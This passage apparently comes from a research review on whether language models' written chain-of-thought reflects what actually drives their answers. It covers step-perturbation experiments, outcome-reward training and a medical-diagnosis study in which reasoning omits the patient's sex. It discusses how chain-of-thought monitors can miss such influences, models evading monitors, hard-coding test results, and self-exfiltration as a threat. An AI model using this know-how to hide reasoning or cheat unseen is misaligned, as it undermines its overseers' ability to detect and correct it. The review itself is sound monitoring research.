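The researchers altered one number and checked only the next result. If they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that used 611 would write 641 instead of 541. Across five steps, the model followed the altered number an average of 39.3% of the time.

The number 511 appears twice, however, and altering both copies gave a very different result:

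| Altered number | Model follows the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The model depends completely on the written 511 when its two copies agree. When they disagree, it usually gets the right result another way, perhaps from the original question. Similarly, altering only the last mention of the sum never changed the final answer, while altering the last two mentions changed it 99.2% of the time. A test that corrupts a single step can miss a strong dependence on the text because the model can detect the contradiction.

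The researchers recorded which tokens the model attended to on other, unaltered sums, then forced it to use the same attention pattern after they had altered the second 511. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1%. When they forced it to use patterns from other altered sums, it did so 14.7% of the time, so forcing an attention pattern does not by itself make the model follow the error.

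So the model seems to use the written number in ordinary text but shift its attention elsewhere when the number looks wrong. If so, corrupting a step changes the process it is meant to measure. This result comes from one step of a simple task, and most other steps showed a weaker effect or none.

The researchers also let the model continue freely after an error and sorted 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3%, the model openly corrected the mistake, and in 3.3% it followed the error to a wrong answer. In 13.3%, it carried the error through its calculation but still stated the correct sum. These last cases are the best evidence that the model got the answer from somewhere other than the written steps.

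In the remaining 10%, the model added a step that made up for the error. For example, when the researchers changed 100 to 500 in the breakdown of 252 + 175, the model wrote 252 + 500 − 325. Kang, Musker and colleagues interpret such steps as justifying an answer the model already had. But 500 − 325 is 175, a number given in the question, so the model could have written this step without knowing the total.

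### Answering straight after the error

If the model has to answer immediately after the altered step, it cannot write a new calculation. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tests steps this way by making small changes to their numbers, and classes a step as decorative if altering it has little effect on the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, testing models on completing a string of brackets, drawing conclusions from rules about invented creatures, and GSM8K.

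They measured the model's margin M, which is its score for the right answer minus its score for the best alternative, scaled so that different models are comparable. The effect of an altered step is the percentage by which the margin shrinks:

drop = 100 × (M_original − M_altered) / |M_original|.

If the margin falls from 10 to 4, the drop is 60% and the right answer is still ahead. At 100%, the two answers are tied. A negative drop means the model became more confident in the right answer.

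| Model | Brackets | Logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% | 20.6% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5% | −52.5% | 61.5% |

Gemma-2-9B is also Jia and Mu's main model. On GSM8K, it loses most of its margin if it has to answer immediately, but it gives a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases if it can continue writing. The two results measure different things, since a smaller margin need not change the answer. Still, we would expect this contrast if the model reads the altered step and then corrects the error in writing.

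Missing text may explain part of the drop. Ye and colleagues compared the complete original reasoning with a version that stopped at the altered step, so the model lost the later steps as well as the correct number. For GSM8K they also scored only the first token of the answer.

The figures for brackets may be low because the alterations had little to do with the question. The researchers changed the number of brackets open at one point, but the task is to say which kind of bracket closes next, and a wrong count need not affect that. On the logic task, they changed statements such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". Ye and colleagues conclude from Gemma's negative score that its reasoning interferes with an answer it already has. The added "No" may instead push the model towards "False", which would raise its confidence whenever "False" is correct.

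The "decay" in the study's title refers to a point after which further steps supposedly have little effect. Ye and colleagues define this point as the step where an alteration causes the largest average drop, and place it 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. Their results vary more than that. The largest drop comes at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, but at the last step on the logic task for both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, so there are no later steps where the effect could decay.

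### Training for correct answers

Whether a model uses its written steps also depends on its training. Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, whatever the model writes before it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. Before and after training, they measured how much its answers depended on its written reasoning.

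Their measure uses truncation. Let p_k be the probability of the model's final answer when it has only the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T the probability when it has all T tokens. Their score is the average distance between the two:

CIR = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T).

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the text and 0.9 for the second half, the score is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms. If the probability is 0.9 throughout, the score is 0.

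Training lowered the score on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended below 0.1. A low score could mean that the model already has a correct answer, or that it is confident in a wrong one and its reasoning never improves it. To see whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had little influence and did not let a second model work out the answer, the reasoning model was 5 points less accurate on average than the model trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

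Some tasks scored low even though they seem to need written steps. In one, the model has to apply a series of operations to a grid of numbers, such as mirroring it and then cutting out part of it. After ordinary training, the model tended to write a vague plan without working out the intermediate grids.

The researchers then took eight such tasks and trained the model on examples of reasoning by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, before the same reinforcement learning. With 64 or 512 examples, the score ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. Because the puzzles were the same, their structure alone did not determine whether the model used its written steps, and the model also had to learn how to write useful ones.

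Yu and colleagues also raised the score without examples by adding it to the reward, and accuracy stayed about the same. Other attempts to reward reliance on reasoning have been less successful. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports no measurable improvement from such a reward and suggests that a model can earn it by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever the text says. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often made vision-language models' reasoning agree less with their answers, and that rewarding agreement led the models to learn shortcuts.

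A CIR score could rise for the reason given in *Why2Speak*, because truncation removes the text as well as its content. But in Yu and colleagues' experiments, a second model also got better at working out the answer from the reasoning alone, even after the researchers removed the stated answer and any restatement of the question. So at least some of the improvement seems to come from what the first model wrote.

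## Medical diagnosis: necessary reasoning that omits an influence

A model that can't reach an answer without writing has to show some of its work, but it can still leave out something that affects the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave a model a difficult medical task with diagnoses it could reach only by reasoning in writing. The patient's sex affected those diagnoses, yet the written reasoning almost never used it.

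### Why necessary reasoning should be readable

Korbak and colleagues argue from serial depth that a long enough chain of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. They add that people can normally understand that text because models learn from human writing to use words in their ordinary senses. They call the combination of these two features the externalized reasoning property. They also think that many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, would take enough planning for the property to apply.

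In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models have more trouble hiding what they are doing when the task requires written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues describe the paper's position as being that earlier monitoring failures came from tasks models could do without written reasoning, so the text in those cases may have been post hoc.

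AI companies rely on similar arguments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes monitoring as most effective against harms that need complex reasoning in its *Issue Brief* (2026). OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model could evade monitors when instructed to. The company has seen no sign of hidden reasoning inside ordinary text, and suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

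Korbak and colleagues claim less than this. Their property implies only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and they warn that the incriminating part could be missing even on a hard task. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists two main ways a reader could miss necessary reasoning: the model could write none, or it could write in a code. Bürger and colleagues instead found reasoning in plain English that left out one influence.

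### Four levels of necessity

They argue that "necessary" is too coarse, because a model may need to write to reach its answer without needing to write about the factor a monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels and illustrate them with a model that diagnoses a patient, where the monitor has to tell whether age affected the diagnosis.

| Level | What needs the written reasoning | Example |
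|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model can diagnose the patient directly. |
| 1 | The answer | The model has to convert the laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in one forward pass. |
| 2 | The factor's influence | Age slightly biases the reasoning itself, and the model can't add its effect at the end. |
| 3.m | At least m forward passes in a row, mainly about the factor | The model has to work on the patient's age for m passes. |

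Each level also meets the conditions of the levels above it in the table.

Level 1 shows how a reader could miss an influence even when the task requires written reasoning. The patient's age stays in the prompt, so at the token where the model gives its diagnosis, it can combine the age with the converted values in its own text. The model needs many written steps for the conversions, but it uses the age in a single forward pass, so the text doesn't show the age's influence.

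The same could happen when a model cheats on a programming task. It might need pages of reasoning to discover that it can't write a working program, and then no further reasoning to decide to hard-code the results the tests expect. At Level 3.m, the cheat itself would need a long plan. The difficulty of the programming task would therefore be a poor guide to whether a monitor will catch the cheating, because that depends on how hard the cheat is.

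### Patients, athletes and hints

To study necessary reasoning, Bürger and colleagues looked for tasks on which reasoning helps a great deal and a lucky guess is unlikely. They chose three:

- **Thyroid disease:** choose one of ten diagnoses from 22 facts about a real patient, such as age, sex, medication and hormone levels.
- **General diagnosis:** choose one of 48 conditions from an artificial patient's age, sex and answers to an interview.
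- **Olympic athletes:** choose one of 14 sports from eight facts, such as the athlete's height, country and host city.

A fourth set, MMLU questions with a hint, served as a check on the method. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemma 4 31B.

One thyroid record describes a 61-year-old man. His TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high at 9.80, which suggests an underactive gland, but his thyroxine, the hormone the gland produces, is normal at 114. The correct label for this combination is "compensated hypothyroid". Qwen3-8B repeats the patient's details, compares his hormone levels with normal ranges, alternates between "primary" and "compensated" for several paragraphs, and gives the correct label. It mentions that he is male only in its opening summary.

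Medical questions don't always require written reasoning. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four medical quiz benchmarks and found that they were no less accurate when they answered directly. A model can answer one of the benchmark questions, about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, by recalling one fact. But to diagnose the thyroid patient, it has to interpret several measurements together and choose between labels that differ in one of them.

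### Estimating an influence from two accuracies

Bürger and colleagues treat the reasoning as necessary if the probability of the correct answer is below 0.01 when the model answers directly. They then delete one sentence from the record, such as the statement of the patient's sex, and measure how much less often the model reaches the correct diagnosis with reasoning. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the sentence and p₀ the share without it, the excess fraction, a measure from epidemiology, is

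R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Here is an invented case:

| Condition | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, sex stated | probability 0.004 |
| With reasoning, sex stated | 500 of 1,000 responses |
| With reasoning, sex deleted | 400 of 1,000 responses |

The direct probability is below 0.01, so the reasoning counts as necessary. R is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0.2, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least 20% of the correct responses, or 100 of the 500.

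The true share could be much higher, because the model may also have used the patient's sex in cases where other evidence would have been enough. Suppose a model relies on one laboratory value whenever it is available, and every diagnosis it makes with that value is correct. Without the value, the model still gets half the diagnoses right from other evidence. R is then 0.5, even though the value influenced every response.

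Next, Bürger and colleagues compare R with the share A of correct responses whose text uses the factor:

score = min(1, A / R).

If 10 of the 500 correct responses draw a conclusion from the patient's sex, A is 0.02 and the score is 0.1. The text then accounts for at most a tenth of the influence that the patient's sex must have had. The score comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, and Bürger and colleagues added the requirement that the reasoning be necessary.

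They calculate a score only if the sentence raises the share of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points, because dividing by a tiny effect would give erratic results. With 1,000 responses per condition, a sentence with no effect would pass this test at most 0.018% of the time, compared with 14% for 100 responses. They use a new batch of responses for the score itself, so that a chance difference in the first batch doesn't inflate R.

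A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled the facts each response used. A fact counted if the response used it to support or rule out a diagnosis, but not if the response only repeated it in the opening summary. The researchers labelled 30 responses by hand and agreed with 93–95% of the model's labels on each task. For every factor that seemed to be missing from the text, they also checked ten responses and agreed with all the labels. When they were unsure, they counted the fact as used, which makes a failure harder to find.

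### What the text leaves out

On the thyroid task, two facts clearly affected Qwen3-8B's answers, but its reasoning almost never acknowledged their influence. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a line about whether there was a "query" over the patient's use of thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The scores for both were close to zero, even among cases where the reasoning was necessary.

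The artificial patients gave similar results for sex and age. Two other facts, a family history of anaemia and the host city of an athlete's Games, also scored below 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. Bürger and colleagues found failures with necessary reasoning in both model families.

On the hinted questions, Qwen3-8B often failed to acknowledge the hint, but it could give the suggested answer directly, so none of these cases counted as necessary reasoning. The two smallest models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, produced some cases that did count, and their scores were again below 1. So even with a hint, a model doesn't always have the suggested answer before it starts writing.

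The 19% and 24% are averages over only those patients for whom the sentence made a difference of more than 8 points. Among about 50 patients with compensated hypothyroidism, 13 met this threshold for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query. The score also covers only influences that make the correct diagnosis more likely, so it excludes any bias that pushes the model towards a wrong one.

The experiment deletes the patient's sex from the record rather than changing it, so it does not show whether the model treats men and women differently. In both of the thyroid records that Bürger and colleagues print, the other sentence states that the patient does not have a query about thyroxine use. It's hard to see why this should help with the diagnosis, and some of its effect may come from the wording, such as the extra mention of thyroxine. The researchers required an effect in more than five patients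 with the same diagnosis, which excludes quirks of a single prompt, but the wording could have the same side effect in every prompt. Replacing the sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length would help to separate this side effect from the effect of the information.

### One pass or many

These omissions would be easy to explain if the model used the patient's sex only in the last step, as it does with age in the Level 1 example. Bürger and colleagues tested this for the two thyroid facts, using the patients with compensated hypothyroidism. They took reasoning that Qwen3-8B had written without the fact and found its settling point by early answering at 20 evenly spaced points. There, they put the missing sentence back into the prompt and had the model answer.

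Normally, the model would reprocess its whole text with the new sentence included. The researchers prevented this by keeping the text's stored activations unchanged, so the model could use the restored fact only in the single forward pass that produced its answer.

| Restored fact | Share of the full effect, text and activations fixed | Share, only the text fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex | about 7% | about 8% |
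| Query on thyroxine | about 14% | about 22% |

If stating the patient's sex normally raises the share of correct diagnoses by 10 points, restoring that information for the last pass alone would raise the share by only 0.7 points. Most of the influence must therefore come earlier and change what the model writes. Bürger and colleagues conclude that these failures reach at least Level 2.

The single-pass mechanism is therefore possible in principle but explains little of the observed behaviour. But this result depends partly on where they restored the fact. By the settling point, the model's text already favours one diagnosis, and one more fact may be unlikely to overturn it. They chose this point because before it the model has usually not done enough of the work, and after it the model may only be restating its choice. The test also covers only one model, one diagnosis and two facts.

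Bürger and colleagues suggest three ways the influence could reach the answer, but leave open which is correct. The fact may influence many small choices in the reasoning, much as an unmentioned hint did in *Thought Branches*. The model may use the fact without mentioning it, for instance by applying different normal ranges to men and women. Or it may reason about the fact internally and leave that reasoning out of the text.

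Their printed responses don't clearly support the idea about normal ranges. Given the full record of the 61-year-old, Qwen3-8B calls a thyroxine level of 114 normal and answers "compensated hypothyroid". When his sex is deleted, it calls the same level "a bit low" and answers "primary hypothyroid". But it also makes this mistake in a response to a record that states his sex and omits his age. Responses to the same record vary a good deal by chance, so the researchers compare thousands of them and make no claims about individual ones.

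### Which influences a reader should expect to see

No text could mention everything that affects a model's answer, so Bürger and colleagues require it to include only the "key" influences. They can't observe which influences are key, so they assume that a fact is key if it has a consistent effect that isn't tiny. This assumption is the weakest step in their argument, as they partly acknowledge. A fact could raise the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points just by changing the answer in cases that were already close, and a doctor who left such a fact out of a written explanation would not necessarily be hiding anything.

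The arithmetic is more secure. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, asked how often a monitor detects an influence in the responses where it really changed the outcome. They proved that the score used by Bürger and colleagues is an upper limit on this rate, and that the lower limit is

max(0, (A + R − 1) / R).

In the invented case, with A = 0.02 and R = 0.2, the rate lies between 0 and 0.1. If the text had used the patient's sex in 20% of correct responses, the score would have been a perfect 1, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 1, because those responses might not have been the ones that the patient's sex influenced. A high score can therefore be misleading, while a score near zero means that the text fails even on the most generous reading. A model could also get a perfect score if its text said that every fact in the record mattered.

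A different problem is that the definition of necessity doesn't show why the model needs written reasoning. Guessing among ten diagnoses would give the correct one a probability of 0.1, so a probability below 0.01 means that the model strongly prefers other answers when it responds directly. It may be unable to work out the diagnosis in one pass, or it may habitually answer "primary hypothyroid" whenever TSH is high and need some text to break that habit. A model can compare several hormone levels with their normal ranges largely in parallel, which it can't do when following the arrows in a cycle problem. So the thyroid task makes written reasoning necessary in practice, but perhaps not because of the serial depth on which Korbak and colleagues base their case.

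The results are therefore stronger evidence against the view that failures occur only in unnecessary reasoning than against the externalized reasoning property. Qwen3-8B wrote out a good part of its work on the thyroid patients, and a reader could follow how it interpreted the hormone levels. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring, and places necessity under one and agreement between the text and the actual computation under another.

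An influence can have obvious effects on a model's behaviour and still be missing from its visible reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) nudged models either with a casual remark or with an order to act on the nudge and conceal it. Monitors caught 60–94% of the changes in behaviour that followed an order. In two of the four settings, the share they caught was 41 to 46 percentage points lower when the nudge was casual, perhaps because the models had no instruction to discuss.

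### Influences that need their own reasoning

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at Level 3.m if m is large enough, because a model that has to work on a factor for many passes in a row will probably write about it. They make exceptions for models that were trained against a monitor, have strong control over what they write, or produce illegible reasoning. They think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested this level, which would explain why the two studies disagree.

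They did not test the idea, and it would be hard to refute as it stands. They don't specify how large m has to be, so anyone could explain a failure by saying m was too small. There is also no established way to tell which passes are mainly about one factor. A model could also use the passes for hidden work while it writes something unrelated, as some models do with filler tokens.

The threshold will also differ between models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives a rough estimate that, without written reasoning, Astra's success rate probably falls to 50% on tasks that take people somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra might need only a single forward pass to handle a factor that forces Qwen3-8B to write several lines.

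Researchers could build a test from a thyroid record by giving the patient's sex only through a puzzle, such as "male if the digit 7 appears an odd number of times in this string". On a long string, Qwen3-8B would have to write out a count to determine the patient's sex, and researchers could vary the string's length to vary the number of steps. The text would then show that the model had worked out the patient's sex, but it might not show how the model used that fact, because the fact could still influence the diagnosis without the model acknowledging it.
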